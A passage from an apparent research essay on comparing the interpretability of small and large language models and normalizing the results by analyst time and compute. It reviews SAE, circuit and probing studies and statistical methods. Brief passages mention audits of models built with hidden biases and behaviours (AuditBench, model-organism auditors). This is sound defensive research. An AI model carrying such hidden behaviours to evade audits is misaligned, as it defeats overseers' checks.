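The second term depends only on the total number of answers, N · r, so for a fixed total, the variance is lowest when N is as large as possible and each unit gets a single answer. Thirty answers per unit made sense for Zimmermann and colleagues, who wanted to know about individual units because they also wanted to publish a dataset for developing automated measures. The best number of answers per unit can also depend on the computing needed to prepare the explanations. If the synthetic pictures for each unit take an hour of GPU time, a second answer on the same unit takes much less computing than a first answer on a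 new one.

The figure for 60 neurons also looks more precise than it is. Any 60 of the 80 neurons will have an average close to that of all 80, because they are most of the set. The variation among the smaller samples suggests that the average of 60 neurons would estimate the average of all DINOv2's neurons with a standard error of about 0.012, roughly twice the value in the table.

In the notation S(M, E), the effort E in these experiments is the fixed set of images and the few seconds or minutes of attention that each participant has. Neither study varied E. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of a score more precise but does not make a unit easier to understand, whereas an analyst who doubles the time spent on an attribution graph may get a higher score.

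### Circuits across Pythia sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, applied one automated procedure to language models from EleutherAI's Pythia suite. All Pythia models learned from the same data, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between developers. The researchers looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 points during training, on four tasks:

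| Task | Example | Correct continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 70 |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | 200 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 200 |

For every connection between attention heads and MLPs, the procedure estimates how much the answer would change if the connection carried activity from a contrasting prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. It computes these estimates from gradients, so it needs the same number of passes through the model at every size. The software then searches for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.

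Tigges and colleagues worked out in detail how the 160-million-parameter model finds the indirect object. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output or suppresses the repeated one. They then measured how much each step contributed in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The contributions were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The circuits differed slightly. For example, the larger models' circuits included a type of duplicate-detecting head that was missing from the 160-million-parameter model's circuit.

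This is the best evidence so far that an explanation from a small model can carry over to a larger one of the same family. It does not show that the larger model would have been equally easy to explain from scratch, because the researchers already knew which steps to look for, partly from earlier work on GPT-2. Their measurements could confirm those steps but were not designed to discover a different mechanism.

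Circuits also tended to contain more heads and MLPs in larger models, so an analyst would have more to read. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. The correlations also don't measure how fast circuits grow. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has about 20 times as many heads and MLPs as the smallest one, so its circuits could contain more of them and still be a smaller fraction of the model.

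Equal numbers of passes still require different amounts of computation, because each pass through the 2.8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 40 times as many operations as one through the 70-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues measured how well the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models perform the tasks but left them out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much computation. They used tasks that small models can do, and all models but the smallest ended up with about the same performance. The study therefore compares explanations of the same behaviour, which the Chinchilla study could not do, but it covers only simple behaviour. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

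### The same tools on random weights

Part of an interpretability score can come from the text or the tool rather than from what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs with the same settings on trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. Two of the random versions matched the trained model's mean and variance in each weight matrix, and one of these also kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third was the original model before any training. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

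For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features. The researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a language model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. On small models such as Pythia 70M, random weights gave lower scores than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the control with random inputs were close to chance.

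The scores also rose with model size for every version except the control. Because this trend appeared even in models that had learned nothing, finding it in trained models doesn't by itself show that larger models learn more interpretable features. Heap and colleagues suspect that the trend comes from the size of the SAE dictionaries. They gave every SAE 64 times as many features as the model's width, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. In a larger dictionary, each feature can be more specific and therefore easier to recognize from a description.

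Random networks can have describable features because text is already structured. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues showed in toy experiments that a random MLP can also preserve this sparse structure and may strengthen it. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

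Other researchers replied that the scoring was at fault. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that SAEs on random weights still learn features for single tokens, which are the easiest to label. All three examples that Heap and colleagues printed for such a network were single-token features. Another commenter pointed to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. That dictionary also contained many single-token features, but the Anthropic researchers could not make much sense of the rest.

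Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread tended to have worse descriptions. They say explicitly that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

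A high score on random weights therefore means that the measure gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, whether or not the model learned them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomizing one block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint, and calls passing such tests "a low bar".

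A useful comparison between sizes would measure how far each model scores above its own random copy. On fuzzing scores, this margin shrinks as Pythia models grow. The random copies already score well on features that are trivial to describe, so the shrinking margin doesn't show that larger models have learned less interpretable features. A score that gave no credit for single-token features would be a better test.

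Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the tool instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with the same data and settings, but fixed either the encoder or the feature directions at random values. In a milder version, each feature direction could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are typical results for Gemma:

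| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.70–0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The near-random version also did almost as well as the fully trained one on automated ratings of the features' descriptions, at 0.87 against 0.90. This is only limited evidence against SAEs, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Completely random directions did much worse on reconstruction and editing, but they matched learned ones at finding concepts, which is more troubling. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Under equal settings, a wider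 model gets a larger dictionary and so more chances of such a match, which alone could make this score rise with model size. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

Even without such biases, small differences between models can be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, partly by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two measures were so unreliable that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

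### Models built to be interpretable

All the studies above apply tools to models that have already been trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company Guide Labs built interpretability into training and measured how it changes with compute. The researchers inserted a module between the transformer and its output that rewrites the final activation as a sum of three parts: concepts with human-readable names, concepts without names, and a remainder. The output is a linear function of this sum, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a predicted token.

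They trained ordinary models and models with the module over a range of about 1,000-fold in compute, in two architectures: one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. Every model with the module used the same library of over 33,000 named concepts. Four metrics improved with compute in both architectures:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Concept loss | How accurately the model detects the named concepts in new text |
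| Independence loss | How much the named and unnamed parts overlap |
| Concept contribution | The share of the output that comes from named and unnamed concepts, not the remainder |
| Concept alignment | How well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model |

For each metric, the researchers fitted a curve of the form m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β), where C is training compute and e is the value the metric approaches. Compute explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. For several metrics, the fitted value of e equaled the metric's theoretical limit, so the curves do not reliably show how good interpretability could eventually become.

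The researchers then compared extrapolations from the small models with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked tokens. The predicted loss was 2.61 nats and the measured loss was 2.72. Three of the four metrics were also close to the predictions. A laboratory could therefore estimate how a large model of this type will score on these interpretability metrics before training it.

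Alignment is the most informative metric because no part of the training directly rewards it. Training directly reduces the first two metrics and raises the third by pushing the remainder towards zero, so all three should improve with more training compute, as training objectives generally do. Concept contribution also gives full credit to unnamed concepts, so a model could score close to 1 while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has described.

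Using the same library for every model probably disadvantaged the small ones. In a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, the module makes up about 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers argue that this overhead raised the small models' prediction loss and made the improvement with compute look steeper than it is. The overhead could have distorted the interpretability metrics in the same way.

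Part of the work of interpretation happens during training. A module with 4% of the parameters uses about 4% of the training compute. For Steerling-8B, that is roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, a little under half of Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for training one CLT on Gemma 2 9B. This figure excludes the work of building the concept library and using it to label more than a trillion tokens. Users of the finished model can then see which concepts contributed to an output without first training a dictionary. But the module explains only the last step before the output, whereas a CLT is meant to show how the model computes its answer layer by layer.

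The constraints also disadvantage a developer if they make the model less capable. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In a more direct comparison of models with and without the module, the researchers found small shifts in how loss falls with compute and no penalty that grew with model size.

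### When equal effort is too little

The same budget may be enough for a small model and far too little for a large one. If so, a protocol that fixes the budget partly measures when the budget runs out, and the large model looks harder to interpret than it would after adequate work. A developer who can put more effort into a large model learns little from its score at a budget chosen for a small one.

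Heap and colleagues' study is open to this objection. They trained their main SAEs on 100 million tokens each, which is about 3,000 tokens per feature for Pythia 70M but fewer than 400 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose dictionary was eight times as large. Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,250 unique activations per feature on Llama-3.1 8B to come close to their best reconstruction. The requirement may differ for Pythia, but the smallest model's SAE probably received far more tokens than it needed and the largest model's far fewer. An undertrained dictionary tends to learn common, simple features first, such as those for single tokens. Too few training tokens could therefore be one reason the gap between trained and random weights narrowed in larger models.

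Repeating the comparison at several budgets can test this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 70, 72 and 72 with 1, 10 and 100 units of effort, and a large one scores 50, 65 and 78. A protocol fixed at 10 units would rank the small model first by 7 points. With 100 units, the order reverses, because the large model keeps improving and the small one does not. If the large model had instead levelled off at 65, the objection would fail, and its lower score would be due to the model and the method rather than too little effort.

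Heap and colleagues varied the number of SAE training tokens for some of their models. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens reconstructed activations much worse, and their automated scores fell steeply in later layers. Results for the 70- and 410-million-parameter models stayed qualitatively similar with 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million, so the original budget was probably adequate for those models. They did not report such a test for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the objection that the budget was too small is strongest.

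Plotting a score at several budgets helps only if the score responds to effort. Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia 1B. These had twice as many features as the model's width, instead of 64 times as many, and only four were active at once. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the automated interpretability scores hardly changed. So a flat curve of those scores would not show that the budget was large enough. Researchers would have to plot reconstruction or causal tests as well.

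Tigges and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring how large a circuit was needed to reach 80% of the model's performance. A larger model can then need a larger circuit without getting a lower score. But they ranked connections with a gradient estimate, and if that estimate becomes less accurate in larger models, it would also produce larger circuits. Ranking connections with more passes per prompt in the largest models would show whether their circuits shrink.

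In the human experiments, researchers could vary the number of reference images or let participants try their own images, and plot each model's score against the time spent. If participants understood ViT-S after nine images but kept improving on ViT-B up to fifty, a test with nine images would underestimate the larger model's interpretability. Since one answer per unit is enough to estimate a model's average, the experiment could cover several levels of effort with about as many answers as Zimmermann and colleagues collected for one.

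## How to normalize interpretability results by cost

Researchers can normalize results by giving every model the same budget, spending the same share of each model's pretraining compute, comparing the resources needed to reach the same quality, or comparing whole effort curves. These methods can rank the same two models differently because they measure different things.

### Four rules applied to one example

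Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train dictionaries on a small model and on a large one with ten times the pretraining compute. They obtain these reconstruction errors, where lower is better:

| Units spent | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If one group spends 1 unit on the small model and another spends 100 on the large one, they will publish errors of 0.30 and 0.20, and the large model will look clearer. Each rule gives a different correction:

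| Rule | Comparison | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | 10 units on each model | 0.20 for the small model, 0.28 for the large one | Which model is clearer after the same amount of work? |
| Equal share of pretraining compute | 10 units on the small model, 100 on the large one | 0.20 for both | Does quality hold up if developers always spend the same percentage on interpretation? |
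| Cost of a fixed quality | Units needed for an error of 0.20 | 10 for the small model, 100 for the large one | How large a budget does a required quality take? |
| Whole effort curves | Every level of spending | The small model is ahead throughout, by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 | Does the answer depend on the budget? |

Results can also change under the same normalization rule. At a tenth of the spending, the equal-share rule compares 1 unit on the small model with 10 on the large one, and the large model comes out slightly ahead, with an error of 0.28 against 0.30. The cost of a fixed quality depends on the target. Reaching an error of 0.28 takes 10 units on the large model and, if error falls linearly with the logarithm of spending, about 1.6 on the small one. The large model then costs about 6 times as much instead of 10, and the exponent β is 0.8 instead of 1.

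Researchers already use the equal-budget rule to compare methods. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for example, compares several kinds of SAE on one layer of GPT-2, using the same number of operations for each. But the budget may suit only one side of a comparison. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) describes a compute-matched test in which the baseline language model had to shrink to 20 million parameters, while the proposed model had 425 million. An equal budget can similarly disadvantage the larger of two subject models.

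Under the equal-share rule, a model's interpretation budget depends on how the developer trained it. The smaller Gemma 2 models had unusually long training, so they would get a far larger budget than ordinary models of the same size, although their dictionaries would take no more compute.

To compare methods at a fixed quality, researchers need to agree on what counts as equal quality. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* aims to show "efficiency at parity of accuracy" for its method, CircuitLasso, measuring accuracy by the number of wrong connections in a circuit and computing time in seconds on one GPU. But missed connections made up 81% of the errors for the linear version of CircuitLasso and 75% for the strongest older method. Someone searching for a dangerous mechanism might care more about missed connections than false ones.

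Dehghani and colleagues also warn against generalizing from one quality target. Method A may reach one level of quality twice as fast as method B, but reach a slightly higher level more slowly than B or not at all. They show an image classifier that learned faster with one training setting but ended up less accurate. Small dictionaries similarly reach a modest error with little compute, then stop improving.

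With effort curves, researchers do not have to choose a single budget or target. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, similarly scores each method by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so the ranking does not depend on one chosen size. Researchers could put cost on the horizontal axis instead. In the invented example, the average error over the logarithm of spending is about 0.21 for the small model and 0.29 for the large one. An average hides any point where the curves cross, so researchers should report it alongside the curves.

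### Estimating a curve from existing runs

Machine-learning researchers had the same problem with hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training a model, such as the learning rate. They usually try many settings and publish the best result, so a method can win just because its developers tried more of them. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose publishing the expected best result after n trials for a range of values of n. Their estimate is

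E[best of n] ≈ Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum covers every score v that occurred, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of all trials that scored v or less. The formula works because the best of n independent trials scores v or less only if all n trials do. If five trials score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80, the expected best score is 62 for one trial, 67.6 for two and 74.6 for five.

These curves often cross. In one test of sentiment classification, simple logistic regression did better than a neural network when researchers ran fewer than 10 trials, and worse when they ran more. In another, the best of three ways to represent words depended on whether the researchers had two hours, a day or ten days. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that matching one published question-answering score by random search would take 18 GPU-days, which the original paper had not mentioned.

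*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula's estimates are too low on average. The bias arises because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials removes the bias and raises the estimates in the example to 69 for two trials and 80 for five. The estimate for five trials is the best score observed, so it depends entirely on one trial, which may have been lucky. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares three estimators on variance and mean squared error as well as bias.

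Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, add confidence bands to the curves. In one of their examples, two samples of 25 trials led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtakes another, and only the bands showed how uncertain both conclusions were. When models differ in size, they advise multiplying the number of trials by the average cost per trial. They also mention a case in which poor handling of hyperparameters led researchers to conclude wrongly that model size should grow faster than training data.

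These methods suit automated interpretability well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* compares its labelling agent with a single request for a label on the same 26 features. The agent cost 34 times as much. A fairer test would request 34 labels per feature, choose the best one, and score it on fresh text. The formula fits human analysts less well because they learn from each attempt, so their attempts are not independent.

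Dodge and colleagues also give a rule for comparing models with unequal budgets. If the model with the larger budget does better, either the model or the budget could be the reason. But if the other model does better, increasing its budget would not change the conclusion, which is why Claude 3.5 Haiku's higher reconstruction error is informative despite the unequal budgets.

The rule assumes that more effort never makes a score worse. That is true when researchers keep the best of several trials by the same measure, but stricter checks or more training can lower an interpretability score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one set of runs in which the score for detecting a concept with a single SAE feature was 0.73 after training on 5 million selected tokens and 0.67 after 500 million.

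### A score that includes effort

Interpretability researchers have also built effort into the score. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. Its accuracy can be misleading because a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block. If the probe learns the pattern from few examples, the later blocks take few bits, so the total is closely related to the area under the probe's learning curve.

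On one layer of the language model ELMo, a probe was 97.5% accurate at finding parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on a control task that gave each word a random label. The tasks differed more in code length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels, which was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs.

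Normalizing probing results by effort would be a good way to compare how easily analysts can read a given concept from models of different sizes. Effort here means the number of labelled examples or the complexity of the probe, and doesn't include the compute for training a dictionary or the time people spend working out a circuit.

### Which costs to count

Even if researchers agree on a rule, measuring cost differently can reverse a ranking. Dehghani and colleagues compared three kinds of language model by number of parameters, number of operations and speed. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but not by operations. The Switch Transformer looks efficient by operations but not by parameter count, because it has many parameters and uses few of them on each token. Two versions of an image model, ViT-B/8 and ViT-B/32,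 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/8 needs 18 times as many operations per image. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting results against every available measure of cost.

When most of the numbers in a computation are zero, researchers can count every operation or only those on nonzero numbers. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), which studies language models with many zero weights, uses both counts, taking the full count from an ordinary model of the same size. If 90% of the weights are zero, the full count is ten times the other. The paper states that its conclusions depend on which count is used. Researchers who train cross-layer transcoders must also choose whether to count operations on inactive features.

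Cost comparisons also need to cover equal amounts of work. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests Jev, a scorer priced per input token. For 100,000 features and 100 passages per feature, one version of Jev cost $2,222, compared with an estimated $3,600 for an earlier method based on Llama 70B. With 200 passages per feature it cost $4,443, and comparing this figure with the earlier estimate would wrongly suggest that Jev was more expensive.

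### Total and direct effects of size

Model size can affect a score because a larger model may be harder to interpret at any given level of effort, and because its size may change how much effort researchers spend. Barez and colleagues write that analysing large models takes much more time and resources, partly because the relevant computations may be spread over more components. But some researchers respond to that difficulty by doing less analysis.

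*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example with the same structure. A contraceptive pill might cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots. The pill's total effect includes both, while its direct effect is the effect it has when the number of pregnancies is held fixed. In interpretability, the total effect of model size is the difference in scores when effort changes with size as it normally would, and the direct effect is the difference at a fixed level of effort.

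Suppose that laboratories normally spend 1 unit on the small model in the invented example and 100 on the large one.

| Effect of size on error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.20 − 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Direct, at 1 unit | 0.40 − 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Direct, at 10 units | 0.28 − 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Direct, at 100 units | 0.20 − 0.15 | +0.05 |

The large model is harder to interpret at every level of effort, but laboratories interpret it with less error because they spend more on it. At 1 unit of spending, its larger size adds 0.10 to the error. Raising spending from 1 to 100 units then reduces the error by 0.20, for a total effect of −0.10.

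Pearl calls an effect "controlled" if researchers choose the fixed level, and "natural" if each case keeps the level it would have had anyway. For one small model that receives 1 unit of effort, the natural direct effect is the same as the controlled effect at 1 unit. The two can differ when averaged over many small models that receive different amounts of effort. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), controlled effects represent direct manipulation, while natural effects can better represent underlying causal mechanisms.

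A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It concerns what the developer actually understands about the model, so the relevant evidence is the large model's score after the effort spent on it. The total effect matters if the developer wants to know whether understanding will keep up as both models and budgets grow. Even a favourable total effect would not be enough if the safety case required an error of 0.15 or lower, because the large model only reached 0.20.

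A claim about the networks themselves, such as that larger ones represent concepts in a more tangled way, requires estimating the direct effect of model size at several levels of effort. Pearl points out that the pill's direct effect on clotting is useful in other societies because it doesn't depend on local pregnancy rates. The direct effect of model size should also carry over between laboratories with different budgets if they use the same methods. The total effect might be quite different at Anthropic than at a university.

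Researchers cannot reliably estimate the direct effect of effort on scores by plotting published values of each, because difficulty influences both. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor looked for hidden biases in language models. Without access to the models' internals, it took an average of 4.1 turns on age bias and 3.1 on race bias, but it scored worst on age and best on race. The auditor probably kept working on the harder cases, but a plot of these results would suggest that effort makes audits worse.

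The remedy is to assign effort in advance. Pearl notes that researchers can rarely test the same patients both with and without a treatment. Networks are easier to study because researchers can train a separate dictionary on the same weights at every computing budget. Analyst time is harder to vary, because someone who has studied a model for one hour cannot then start a ten-hour study of it from scratch, so different analysts would have to work at each level.

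### Adding human hours to compute

The usual way to add different kinds of cost is to convert them to money. *Escher-Loop* (2026), which compares AI agents at equal budgets, counts an input token as a quarter of an output token because the provider charges a quarter as much for it. No such price list exists for converting analyst hours into FLOPs, and wages and GPU prices vary widely.

The result can depend heavily on the prices. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100 hours for a CLT on Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for one on Gemma 2 9B. Suppose an analyst then spends 150 hours on each model. The prices below are assumptions.

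| Price per GPU-hour | Price per analyst hour | Total for 2B | Total for 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $200 | $30,200 | $33,800 | 1.1 |
| $3 | $100 | $15,600 | $26,500 | 1.7 |
| $10 | $50 | $9,600 | $45,900 | 4.8 |

The work is the same in every row, but the larger model costs from 10% more to almost five times as much. A single total would therefore reflect local prices more than differences between the models. Reporting GPU-hours and analyst hours separately lets readers apply their own prices. If one model needs less of both for the same quality, there is no need to convert them to money. Here, the 9B model needs more compute and the same amount of human time, so it is more expensive at any prices.

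The conversion rates researchers choose are also somewhat arbitrary. In *How to train your model organism*, each call to a tool that examines the model's internals counts as two turns. The auditor had a limit of 15 turns, but without such tools it used only 3.4 on average and never reached the limit. Two audits with the same limit can therefore involve very different amounts of work, so researchers should record the effort used as well as the limit.

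### Sharing the cost of a dictionary

If a dictionary costs F and analysing each prompt costs v, the average cost of a prompt is

F/n + v

where n is the number of prompts that share the dictionary. Take the two CLTs again, and assume that each prompt takes another 0.1 GPU-hours on the 2B model and 0.4 on the 9B model. With one prompt, the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute per prompt. With 10,000 prompts the ratio is about 6.5, and it approaches 4 as more people use the dictionaries. Two researchers could therefore report very different effects of size without disagreeing about any measurement.

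Labels can also be reused across prompts, which lowers the cost per prompt. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that labelling a CLT feature and checking the label costs 2.35 cents. Covering all 4,188 features active on one Llama prompt would cost $98, and covering only the 100 most important would cost $2.35. Over 2,000 prompts, only about 4,400 different features remained after pruning, so labelling each one once would cost $103, or about 5 cents per prompt. The saving depends on how often features recur across prompts. If a larger model has more specialized features, each label will apply to fewer prompts.

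Whether sharing work across analyses saves time or compute can depend on steps that researchers don't count. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits for many behaviours, which takes about 600,000 passes through the model, and does not claim to save compute overall. By contrast, in the wider literature on explaining AI, *Unifying VXAI* (2025) finds that most researchers who report time measure only how long it takes to generate an explanation for a fixed input and model. For an attribution graph, that would include tracing the graph but not training the dictionary.

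A useful report gives F and v separately. It should also give the full cost of producing anything the researchers obtained for free, such as a public dictionary. Authors should not divide F by the number of people they hope will use the dictionary later. Readers can choose n themselves. A laboratory that trains a dictionary for one safety review needs the n for that review, while a university that downloads the dictionary can reasonably consider v alone.

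### Abandoned attempts and unfinished investigations

The published runs may be a small part of a project's cost. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports its costs unusually openly. Its final search for models of the visual cortex cost $539 in AI agent fees, after about $4,500 of exploratory runs, so counting only the final search would understate the cost about ninefold. The paper marks which figures are estimates or lower bounds and mentions one run whose cost was lost. These figures exclude the compute for running the models that the agents built.

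Few papers are this thorough. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a language-processing conference. Only 14% gave running times, and only 10% gave the number of hyperparameter trials. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, now asks in its checklist whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more compute than the reported experiments. But authors can satisfy the checklist with a general "yes". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers the compute question by pointing to a sentence that describes the computing environment.

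Failed cases can also cost more than successful ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. The researchers first estimated their labelling costs from easy-to-interpret features. This underestimated the amount of output 2.2-fold, because the language model gave short answers about clear features and wrote up to its output limit about ambiguous ones.

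The same study shows why cost per success can mislead. Judging all 141 features cost $28.76, or $1.69 per useful feature found. Judging only the features that recurred across separately trained dictionaries cost $2.94, or $0.33 per useful feature. Dividing total cost by cost per useful feature shows that the cheaper search found only about 9 useful features, while the full search found 17. The cheaper search also needed several dictionaries, and the researchers had not recorded the compute used to train them.

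Investigations that end without an explanation still provide information. If an analyst gives up after four hours, the time needed is unknown but longer than four hours. Statisticians call such data censored, and they deal with them routinely in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share of cases still unexplained after time t as

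U(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …

with one factor for each time up to t at which an analyst explained a case. Here d is the number of cases explained at that time, and n is the number still under investigation just before it.

Suppose an analyst tries to explain eight prompts. Three take 1, 2 and 3 hours to explain. The analyst abandons one just after two hours and the other four at a 4-hour limit. The successes take 2 hours on average, but the analyst spends about 24 hours in total, or 8 per success. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unexplained after three hours is U(3) = 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 0.60, so about 40% of prompts would be explained within that time. The median time is longer than 4 hours, but the data cannot show how much longer.

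This method assumes that analysts do not abandon the hardest cases first, but they probably do. Setting the same time limit for every prompt would prevent the resulting bias. Current tools may also be unable to explain some behaviours, so researchers should report the share of cases explained within each length of time instead of an average time for all cases.

Automated methods produce censored data too. MechRL compares methods by the number of passes needed to find a circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.9. One older method, ACDC, did not always reach that level, so MechRL marks those failures and gives the best result instead. Leaving out the failures would have made ACDC look more reliable and seem to need fewer passes. In the invented example, the cost of reaching an error of 0.15 on the large model should likewise be reported as "more than 100".

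### Analyst skill and better methods

An expert can usually learn more about a model in an hour than a beginner can. The simplest way to account for this is to have the same people study both models, with half of them starting on the small model and half on the large one. If everyone started on the same model, practice on it would count in favour of the other. Each analyst should work on different prompts for the two models, matched for difficulty, so that an explanation found in one model doesn't reveal the explanation in the other.

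Analyst skill is easier to hold constant when the analyst is an AI agent, but the agent's limitations can then be mistaken for the tool's. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, and sometimes a tool revealed relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Researchers should therefore score separately whether the tool revealed the evidence and whether the analyst drew the right conclusion. The researchers also had to develop several stages of filtering before the agents could use the output of SAEs, and such preparation should be included in the cost record.

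Methods improve over time, as analysts do. Researchers can best remove this effect by rerunning the current method on the older model. If that is too expensive, they can run both methods on one public reference model. For example, if the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, they can multiply new costs by five to compare them with old ones. This correction is approximate, because a new method, such as sparse kernels, can help more at some model sizes than at others. A second reference model of a different size would show how much the correction varies. Falling prices for AI models are another reason to record tokens and dates as well as dollars.

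### Is cost a property of the model?

One could object that normalizing by cost solves nothing, because the cost of interpreting a model depends on current tools as much as its score does, and so is no more a property of the network. A better algorithm could reduce the cost of interpreting the larger model without changing its weights.

A single figure, such as 4,000 GPU-hours to interpret a model, depends on the method, target and team as well as the model. It gives at most an upper limit on the difficulty, since a method that needs less compute may exist. Comparisons can still be informative. If one method needs ten times the compute on the larger of two models, with the same target and equally good tuning, then something about the models causes the difference for that method. If several unrelated methods show a similar ratio, a flaw shared by all of them becomes a less likely explanation.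 If the ratios differ widely, the result should be attributed to the methods.

The normalized result is useful even when it depends on the tools. A developer preparing a safety case has to work with existing methods, so what matters is how much analyst effort and computing those methods require now. Only the broader claim that large networks are inherently harder to understand needs evidence from many methods.

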